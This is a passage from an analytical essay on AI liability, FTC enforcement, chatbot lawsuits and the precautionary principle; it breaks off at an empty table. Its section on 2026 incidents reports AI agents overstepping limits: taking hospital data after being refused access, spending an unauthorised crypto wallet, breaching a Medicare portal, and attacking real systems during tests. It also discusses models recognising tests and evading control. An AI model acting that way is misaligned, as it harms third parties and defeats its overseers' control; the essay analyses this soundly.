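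In July 2025, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest. Campbell alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage even if they personally were likely to repay. She also said Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. The company agreed to start testing them and report to her office.

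Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton applied the law against deception to Pieces Technologies, which had sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which Paxton alleged was probably inaccurate. It settled in September 2024 without a fine, agreeing to disclose how it calculated such figures and to warn customers about harmful uses of its products. The company would have needed about 300,000 test summaries with no severe error to support the advertised rate with 95% confidence. The case was a form of precaution because Paxton did not have to identify an injured patient, but it depended on the company having made a claim he could test.

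The prospect of a penalty can also make other companies more careful. Suppose testing and correcting a lending model costs T, the penalty for discrimination is F, and the chance of having to pay it is q. A company that cares only about money will test the model if

q > T/F

If testing costs $250,000 and the penalty is Earnest's $2.5 million, a company has a financial incentive to test only when its chance of being penalized is above 10%. If federal agencies stop looking for violations and that chance falls from 12% to 6%, the company will stop testing, even though its model is just as likely to harm applicants as before. States could restore the incentive by doubling the penalty or finding more violations, but finding more takes staff.

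### How likely is "likely"?

The unfairness test covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is injured. But lawyers disagree about how probable the injury must be.

In 2016 the FTC ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file with information about 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network. Nobody had shown that a thief had used the file. The FTC said that a practice could be unfair even if the probability of injury was low, provided the injury could be large. Price's low bar rests on the same reasoning. A federal appeals court doubted that "likely" could mean this, but in 2018 it threw out the FTC's order for being too vague, without settling the question.

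Suppose each of the 9,300 patients had a 1% chance of identity theft. If these risks were independent, about 93 patients would become victims, and there would almost certainly be at least one. But if everything depended on whether one thief found the file, there would be a 99% chance that nobody was hurt and a 1% chance that all 9,300 were. The expected number of victims is 93 either way. If "likely" means more likely than not, the FTC could act in the first case but not in the second.

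This reading covers many of the harms that concern Gebru and her colleagues. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000 will almost certainly injure someone if millions use it. The reading would not cover a model with a 1% chance of helping a terrorist cause a single disaster, however many people the disaster killed.

The FTC's willingness to act early also depends on who runs it. In 2024 it charged Rytr, whose AI writing tool could turn a few words into a detailed customer review. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the complaint did not identify a fake review that anyone had posted. One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became chair under Trump, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr.

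Under the same administration, the FTC began investigating the leading AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena reportedly runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026)). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

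The demands are meant to gather evidence and do not establish that either company broke the law. To bring an unfairness case over an agent that escaped from a test, the FTC would have to show that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury, which may be difficult if the agent got into another company's computers and no consumer lost anything. A deception case would be easier, and the requested marketing material could provide evidence for one. The FTC could bring such a case if a company told customers that a safeguard was working when its own records showed otherwise, and it would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

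## Making developers liable

Government agencies choose which companies to pursue, and those choices can change after an election. People injured by an AI system can also sue for compensation. Such suits are one way to hold developers accountable for their products' outputs, as Gebru and her colleagues demanded, but they make a developer careful beforehand only if it expects to pay.

### When the prospect of paying works

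The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a danger better. Companies usually know more than officials about the risks of their own work, which favours liability. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts get involved only when somebody sues, while inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims are unlikely to sue.

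A hypothetical start-up has $20 million and an AI system that might cause $100 million of harm. If it does, the victims will sue and take everything the firm has. The table shows how much the firm might spend on testing, in millions of dollars.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of harm | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 2.0 | 0.40 |
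| Basic | 0.1 | 1% | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| Thorough | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.7 | 0.54 |

Thorough testing is better overall because it costs $400,000 more than basic testing but reduces the expected harm by $800,000. The start-up can lose only $20 million, though, so thorough testing reduces its expected payment by just $160,000. It will choose basic testing, which leaves the harm five times as likely. The firm would pay for thorough testing only if it had more than $50 million to lose, or more than $100 million if victims had only an even chance of winning compensation.

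A regulator could require thorough testing but might not know which tests to ask for. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed mathematically that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that it generally makes sense to use both.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives. Product liability lies between the two. A seller can be liable for a defective product even if it took care, but the victim has to prove a defect, such as an unnecessarily dangerous design or a missing warning.

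Under a negligence rule, a start-up with only $40 million to lose would test thoroughly if courts regarded that as reasonable care, because testing would free it from liability altogether. Strict liability has a different advantage, which *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) explains. A company that must pay for harm it causes despite taking care also has a reason to do less of the dangerous activity, which here means releasing fewer risky systems. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining 0.2% risk, however many risky systems it releases.

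### The chatbot cases

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025, a federal judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, before the court had decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused his death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims both negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT made Adam psychologically dependent, discouraged him from confiding in his family and encouraged his suicide, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use.

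In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). The court's order lists *Raine* among them (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By August Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to join the coordinated cases, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

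Some of the people who died had never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg of Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 a judge refused to pause a separate federal suit over the two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI is to blame.

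In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In April, Edelson PC filed seven suits over the shooting, and The Guardian (2026) reported 30 more in September. The families in the April suits allege that OpenAI's safety staff had reviewed the killer's account eight months before the shooting and urged the company's leaders to tell the police, but the leaders only closed the account. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised. If the families are right, the case illustrates Shavell's point about knowledge, since no regulator would have seen the conversations on that account.

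### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

In 1991 a US appeals court ruled that the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms was not liable to two mushroom hunters who had relied on the book, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product in the sense that a car is. AI companies would like similar treatment for what their models write.

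The judge in Garcia's case distinguished defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks, from the ideas its characters expressed. At that early stage, she declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. According to an analysis on Mondaq, whether the chatbot was a product remained an open question. Because of the settlement, no higher court will review her reasoning.

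The same dispute has come up in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the killer plan the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Companies may also cite Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That argument looks weaker for a chatbot, because it writes its own replies.

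### Who or what caused the harm?

Many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already in danger, so a family that sues has to show that their relative would not have died without it. Civil courts generally ask whether this is more likely than not. If a chatbot raised the number of suicides from 2 to 3 per 100,000 users, it would have caused a third of the deaths. A family relying on those figures alone would lose, because the death would probably have happened anyway. If every family lost, the company would pay nothing for the deaths its product did cause. If the chatbot raised the number to 5, every family could win, including the two in five whose relative would have died regardless. Records of the conversations can help a court determine which deaths the chatbot caused.

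A court may also have to decide whether a model's developer or the business that deploys it is liable. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that policies work better when lawmakers can identify who is best placed to prevent a harm. If a model invents drug doses for all its users, the developer is best placed to correct it. If a clinic removes the model's warnings and lets it prescribe unsupervised, the clinic should probably be liable for the result. Making both liable gives each a reason to check the other, though each may also hope the other will pay.

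Harms such as discrimination are harder to bring to court. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) describe three obstacles in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*: companies keep too few records, victims struggle to show they have a right to sue, and experts disagree about how the systems work. In one case, Black video-makers accused YouTube of restricting their work because of their race, but the court found no evidence of intent. Drivers in the Netherlands did better against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, because European data law let them demand information about how software assigned their work. Metcalf and colleagues want impact assessments that the public can challenge in court, so that people don't have to reconstruct a company's decisions from outside.

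### New rules in Europe and rival bills in America

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. A victim has to prove that a defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of property or personal data.

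A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose what it knows. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a system is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company has to disprove it.

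The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so people in the position of the Workday applicants could not use it to get evidence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have included claims of discrimination by a recruitment tool. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Harm-focused critics have therefore gained much more for injured chatbot users than for unfairly rejected job applicants.

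A company can also escape liability under the directive if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may limit or remove this defence. Where it applies, victims cannot get compensation under the directive for harm from dangers that science had not yet recognised, and those dangers are the usual reason for wanting precaution.

American lawmakers disagree about whether to make developers more or less liable. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. California has barred defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the system. In the US Senate, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the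 AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. This would give companies a reason to disclose that information, but patients could be left able to sue only their doctor.

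### Liability for catastrophe

The three positions differ less on liability than on the proposed pause. Gebru and ITIF both support it, and so do several people who worry mainly about catastrophe. Lawmakers can pass such a law without first agreeing on the probability of a disaster, because each company makes its own estimate and pays if it is wrong. A company that considers extinction impossible, for example, should expect no cost from liability for it.

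The legal scholar Gabriel Weil made the fullest case for making developers liable in 2024, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, so that developers would be strictly liable.

But no court can compensate for an extinction, because no developers, victims or judges would be left. Courts would also struggle to compensate for smaller catastrophes. If an AI-designed disease killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, and even the richest developer, like the start-up with $20 million, would be unable to pay in full.

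Weil's answer is to make developers pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that cannot find enough volunteers for a clinical trial, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and damages their health. A more capable system with the same fault might have done far worse. He would therefore add punitive damages, payments beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. If r is the chance of a catastrophe of size H, and m is the chance that a smaller accident brings the developer to court first, the extra damages should be

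r × H / m

At $10 million a life, the death of all 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If the chance of extinction is one in a billion, the expected loss is $80 million, and if the chance of a near miss is 1%, the court should add $8 billion to the damages. If the chance of extinction is one in a million instead, the court should add $8 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would raise the amount they could pay and give insurers a reason to inspect them. But insurers can also pay only so much, and they may refuse to cover a risk they cannot estimate.

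The formula would also require a jury to settle the disagreement about probability. A victim's expert might put r at one in a million while the company's expert puts it at zero. To avoid this, the economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2023 that damages be multiplied for each warning sign in an accident, such as deception or self-improvement by the system. If each sign doubled the damages, four signs would multiply them by 16. A jury can count signs more easily than it can estimate the chance of extinction, but somebody still has to choose the multiplier.

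American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's losses, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. If a near miss cost its victim $1 million, a court could probably award about $9 million in punitive damages, far less than the $8 billion in the example. A catastrophe may also happen without a near miss. A system capable enough to hide its intentions might do no visible harm until it could no longer be stopped, and by then its developer would have paid no damages.

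Campaigners from both camps have already gone to court together to seek an injunction rather than damages. In November 2026 Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced systems, joined a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that acted without human control, including one that got into an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The month before, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe, and Iowa's suit also objected to how the company tests autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling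 Up at OpenAI* (2026).

The groups want an injunction, a court order that would make the companies change what they do. An injunction can take effect before a disaster, and it works even against a company that could not pay for the damage. But the judge will have to decide whether the incidents so far are strong enough evidence that worse ones will follow.

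## How plausible must a feared harm be?

European law can give a judge some help in deciding whether today's incidents point to worse ones. Regulators and courts in Europe have spent decades separating risks worth acting on from speculation, mostly in disputes about food, chemicals and medicines.

### Reasonable grounds for concern

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires officials to have "reasonable grounds for concern" that a product could endanger health or the environment more than the EU is willing to accept before they rely on the principle. Officials must first identify a possible harmful effect. Scientists then evaluate it as completely as the data allow and describe what remains uncertain. If the risk is still unclear, officials may act without proof of cause and effect or a numerical probability. They should also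 consider the views of a credible minority of scientists.

The European Commission treated the acceptable level of risk as a political question. Its possible remedies ranged from funding research to a total ban, and it warned against aiming for zero risk. It said a precaution should last as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, so new findings can end it and it needs no fixed end date. The Commission noted that makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives already had to supply evidence of safety before selling them, but said that lawmakers could not extend this burden to every product. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC would extend it to every large AI model.

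A court applied similar reasoning in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99) in 2002. EU governments had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers gave animals to speed their growth. They feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, which could make a related human medicine useless. Researchers had evidence that resistance could spread this way, but had not established that it was harming patients. The EU's own scientific committee saw no immediate risk.

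The judges held that regulators do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real, but may not act on "mere conjecture", as quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case. They upheld the ban, according to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Politicians could depart from the committee's conclusion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The case shows that a court can uphold a ban to prevent a harm nobody has yet recorded, as long as there is scientific support for the steps that would lead to it.

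### Plausibility and proportion

The philosopher David Resnik argued in 2003 that a threat can be plausible even when nobody can say how probable it is. He would judge plausibility by criteria such as whether the hypothesis fits what scientists already know, whether it resembles other well-supported cases, and how much it explains. Suppose a chemist worries that a new sweetener will damage people's kidneys, because the body turns it into a substance that damages the kidneys of rats. A neighbour worries that it will cause earthquakes. Neither can give a probability, but only the chemist's worry is plausible enough to be worth testing.

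Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible before anyone applies the maximin rule depends on a similar judgment. In 2006 he added this requirement to three conditions he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. He did not fully explain what makes an outcome realistic, so a regulator who adopted his principle would still need something like Resnik's criteria.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) connects the evidence with the remedy. A version of the principle might, for example, require restrictions on any activity for which scientists can describe a plausible mechanism for catastrophe. Steel also requires a proportionate remedy. Officials should prefer the remedy with the fewest harmful side effects among those that pass his test of consistency.

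Steel used climate change as an example. Greenhouse gases could lead to disaster through a well-understood mechanism. An opponent may say that a carbon tax could also lead to disaster by wrecking the economy, but has to support that claim with an equally well-understood mechanism. If the opponent cannot, the principle recommends the tax without contradicting itself.

### When mistakes cost more

Price's low bar for taking a catastrophe seriously relies on what philosophers call inductive risk, the idea that the amount of evidence we need depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists should demand more evidence before concluding that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than before concluding that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

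A short calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that people start with odds of 1 to 999 that a product is dangerous. A new piece of evidence is L times as likely to appear if the product is dangerous as it is if the product is harmless. If a precaution costs C and prevents a harm of size H, it is worth taking when

(1/999) × L > C/(H − C)

With C = 1, L has to be about 250 if H = 5, but only about 10 if H = 100. Suppose dangerous products fail a laboratory test 60% of the time and harmless ones fail it 5% of the time, so that L = 12 for a failed test. One failure would justify the precaution against the larger harm, but would be far too little evidence to justify it against the smaller one.

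If H is 10,000, starting odds of 1 to 999 are already high enough to justify the precaution before anyone has run a test. This is a serious problem if those odds were only a guess. A plausibility test is useful because it requires people to defend the odds before multiplying them by an enormous loss.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. That would keep value judgments out of the laboratory if the probabilities came straight from the data, but often somebody has to interpret the data first. Heather Douglas described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes overregulation more likely, and leaving them out makes underregulation more likely. Researchers who read an AI agent's records face the same choice when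 they decide whether an ambiguous action was an innocent mistake.

### The critics' standard

The German organisation AlgorithmWatch objects to how people obtain probabilities of AI catastrophe. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) distinguish frequencies observed in repeated trials, such as coin flips, from the personal judgments researchers collect by polling experts about human-level AI. They quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's statement that for existential risk from AI "there is no reference class", meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate. They argue that putting such judgments into a formula gives a false impression of precision and hides how little is known.

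The polls themselves provide good evidence for this complaint. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. A different group of researchers gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. No respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions, but numbers this sensitive to wording are a poor basis for choosing between a 5% threshold and a 10% one.

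Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists overlook dangers that work slowly through institutions. In their example, human rights violations erode democracy, and governments then fail to cooperate and cannot deal with existential threats when these appear. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend), and think it gets less attention because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that researchers would have to study how common this bias is.

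That is a fair challenge to anyone who considers only one of the two paths. But the institutional path has no observed frequency either, and it has at least three uncertain links. A regulator who accepted only observed frequencies would have to reject both paths. Loi and colleagues, however, want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" and are willing to use forecasting methods, as long as these leave room for rights and justice.

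Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, appeals to safety engineering, a field in which she has worked on systems as dangerous as nuclear plants. Safety engineers define what a system is for and where it will operate. They then list the hazards, trace each one back to the failures that could cause it, and gather evidence that those failures are rare enough. Khlaaf has criticised AI companies for comparing their products with nuclear technology without accepting the same discipline. She also argues that testing what a model can do is different from establishing that a system containing it is safe to use.

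Vague predictions of extinction often fail her standard because they skip the steps between a fault and the deaths it would cause. The standard is equally hard for AI companies to meet. Safety engineers do not wait for a documented harm, and they expect the builder to provide evidence of safety. A nuclear operator does not get a licence by pointing out that its reactor has never melted down, and a company that cannot say what people will use its model for can hardly complete the hazard analysis.

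### Estimating something that has never happened

Safety engineering also provides a reply to the argument about frequencies, because engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. Suppose a reactor's main cooling system fails once in 100 years, the backup fails one time in 1,000 when needed, and the containment building fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, a release of radiation should happen about once in 10 million years. Engineers can estimate this rate by testing each part, even though nobody could observe it directly.

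Multiplying failure rates assumes that the failures are independent. A flood might disable both cooling systems at once, which would make the accident much more likely than the product of their failure rates. With AI the problem could be worse, because a system trying to avoid detection might look for a way past every safeguard. Its developer could not safely multiply the safeguards' failure rates.

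Experiments can still provide evidence about individual steps. Researchers can give an agent a task that it can finish more easily by breaking a rule, change one condition at a time, and count how often it breaks the rule. Such evidence resembles that in *Pfizer*, where scientists could study how resistance spreads without waiting for a patient to die. The critics' forecasts also did best when they were based on a known mechanism.

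Cotra (2026), who takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, describes the limits of such experiments in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. An artificial test can also exaggerate a danger if it puts a model in a situation it would rarely encounter in use.

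### What agents did in 2026

Incidents outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents disobeyed instructions or did things nobody had authorised. Most happened in May or June. In one case, a model took 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models' written reasoning had included doubts about whether to go ahead.

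An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

Anthropic's models also caused incidents. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a security exercise set by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems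 after being told that they were in a simulation.

These cases provide observed frequencies of the kind Loi and colleagues want, but the frequencies vary widely. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 records of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one incident per 47,000. It later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found only the same four, or one per 120 million. Each figure depends on the tasks, the safeguards and how many records gave the model a chance to do harm, so none is the true rate of misbehaviour, and even an observed frequency requires somebody to choose a reference class.

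The incidents also differ in what they show about the models. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real computer by mistake. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later withdrew that claim, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real systems, but not why a model would continue after seeing signs that a system was real. The OpenAI models that questioned whether they had permission are better evidence of a failure to respect limits.

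### From an incident to a catastrophe

Several further things would have to happen before an agent like these caused a catastrophe.

| Step | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its instructions in a real system | Recorded repeatedly |
| It continues after questioning whether it has permission | Recorded in some agents' written reasoning |
| Its developer does not notice for months | Recorded |
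| It pursues an aim of its own across many tasks | Inferred |
| It defeats determined efforts to stop it | Inferred |
| People die on a huge scale or permanently lose control | Inferred |

In the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, the agents were trying to finish the work they had been given. That is dangerous, but it differs from secretly pursuing an aim that lasts from one task to the next. If each of the three inferred steps had a 50% chance once the previous ones had occurred, the chance of all three would be one in eight; at 10% each, it would be one in 1,000. A regulator cannot tell from the recorded incidents which of these invented figures is closer, but both are far above Price's one in 10 million.

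Joe Benton, a researcher who left Anthropic's safety team in August, expects the later steps to follow. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) predicts "much worse to come" if progress continues at its present pace and the industry does not give safety a higher priority. His forecast depends on future systems being much more capable, so the incidents so far, most of them harmless, neither refute nor confirm it.

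Anthropic has tried to judge the whole chain. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to low. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic divides the argument into separate claims. It considers severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect "very unlikely", but thinks its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. It also warns that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence against such misalignment.

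In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

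Inductive risk explains how Jurkovic and colleagues could agree with the rating and still find the evidence inadequate. A best guess is good enough for many decisions, but when a mistake could be catastrophic, people should want stronger evidence before they stop investigating. A rating that depends on models' limited capabilities also goes out of date as the models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the danger that AI speeds up the development of its own successors. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

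Outsiders cannot easily check such judgments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. That reason may be genuine, but a legislature using the published assessment to decide about AI would have to take much of it on trust. The *Pfizer* judges, by contrast, could compare the politicians' reasons with the scientists' findings.

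Under these tests, a catastrophic loss of control is more than conjecture, because scientists can describe a mechanism and the early steps have happened in real systems. That justifies the Commission's lighter remedies, such as research and warnings, as well as inexpensive restrictions. OpenAI says it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and now monitors all of that activity for misbehaviour. These measures easily meet Steel's conditions, since nobody has described a plausible way that better monitoring of a test could cause a catastrophe.

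A long ban on training more powerful models is harder to justify on the same evidence. Its supporters have to defend the inferred steps as well as the recorded ones, and show that milder measures would not be enough. Under Steel's test, opponents who argue that a ban might delay a system that would have stopped a pandemic also have to support each step of their argument. Neither side can yet point to a recorded case of AI preventing a pandemic or causing the feared catastrophe.

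## One principle with two thresholds, or two principles?

Even if harm-focused critics and catastrophe-focused advocates agreed on how plausible a catastrophe is, they might still disagree about who should decide what to do and whose losses count. In that case, better evidence alone would not end their dispute. If agreeing on plausibility would settle it, both groups hold the same precautionary principle, and the critics only want more evidence before applying it. The critics may also seldom need such a principle, because most of the harms they cite have already happened.

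### Three readings and how each could fail

If the two camps share one principle, they would apply the same remedy to the same kinds of damage, with the same burden of proof, and differ only in how much evidence they require before acting. This reading fails if critics who came to accept the evidence for a catastrophe would still reject a pause. It also fails if they demand a lot of evidence for one harm and almost none for another of similar size, because they would then have no single threshold to compare with the other camp's.

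On the two-principle reading, the camps disagree about what counts as damage, who must prove what, and who decides, so changing the evidence threshold would not settle their disagreement. This reading is wrong if they agree on all three whenever they agree about the facts.

According to the prevention reading, the critics mostly act against harms with known causes and likelihoods, and only some of their demands are precautionary. This reading is wrong if most of their demands would apply before anyone had recorded a harm of that kind. It is compatible with either of the other readings, which concern only the demands that need a precautionary principle.

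Suppose a study that everyone trusts puts the chance that the next large model will kill a million people at 1%. If the critics share the signatories' principle, they will support a pause on the signatories' terms. If they hold a rival principle, they may well want to stop the model but will still object to a pause in which AI laboratories help write the rules for starting again.

Events in 2026 came fairly close to this experiment. The evidence about loss of control became stronger as AI agents broke rules in real systems, yet Gebru still did not favour a pause, which fits the rival-principle reading. But she also distrusted much of the evidence because it came from AI companies, so the shared-principle reading is still possible. Public Citizen, which also focuses on present-day harms, joined campaigners on advanced AI in a lawsuit over such agents, which fits the shared-principle reading.

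The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the pause letter, comes close to the shared-principle reading. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he treats whether existential risk is real as a core issue between the camps. He writes that if Meredith Whittaker is right to call it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", there is a strong case for spending the money on something else, but if the risk is real, trying to silence people who work on it is misguided.

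Häggström complains that AI ethicists rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for existential risk, and he looks for psychological reasons. A simpler explanation for some of these ethicists is that they object mainly to who controls AI, so they don't need to refute an argument about superintelligence. The missing rebuttals may therefore be a sign that the two sides hold rival principles.

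The readings are easier to test on proposals than on people because neither camp is unanimous. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that some signatories did not agree with it completely.

### Five cases

| Case | Damage | Evidence | Remedy | Burden of proof | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
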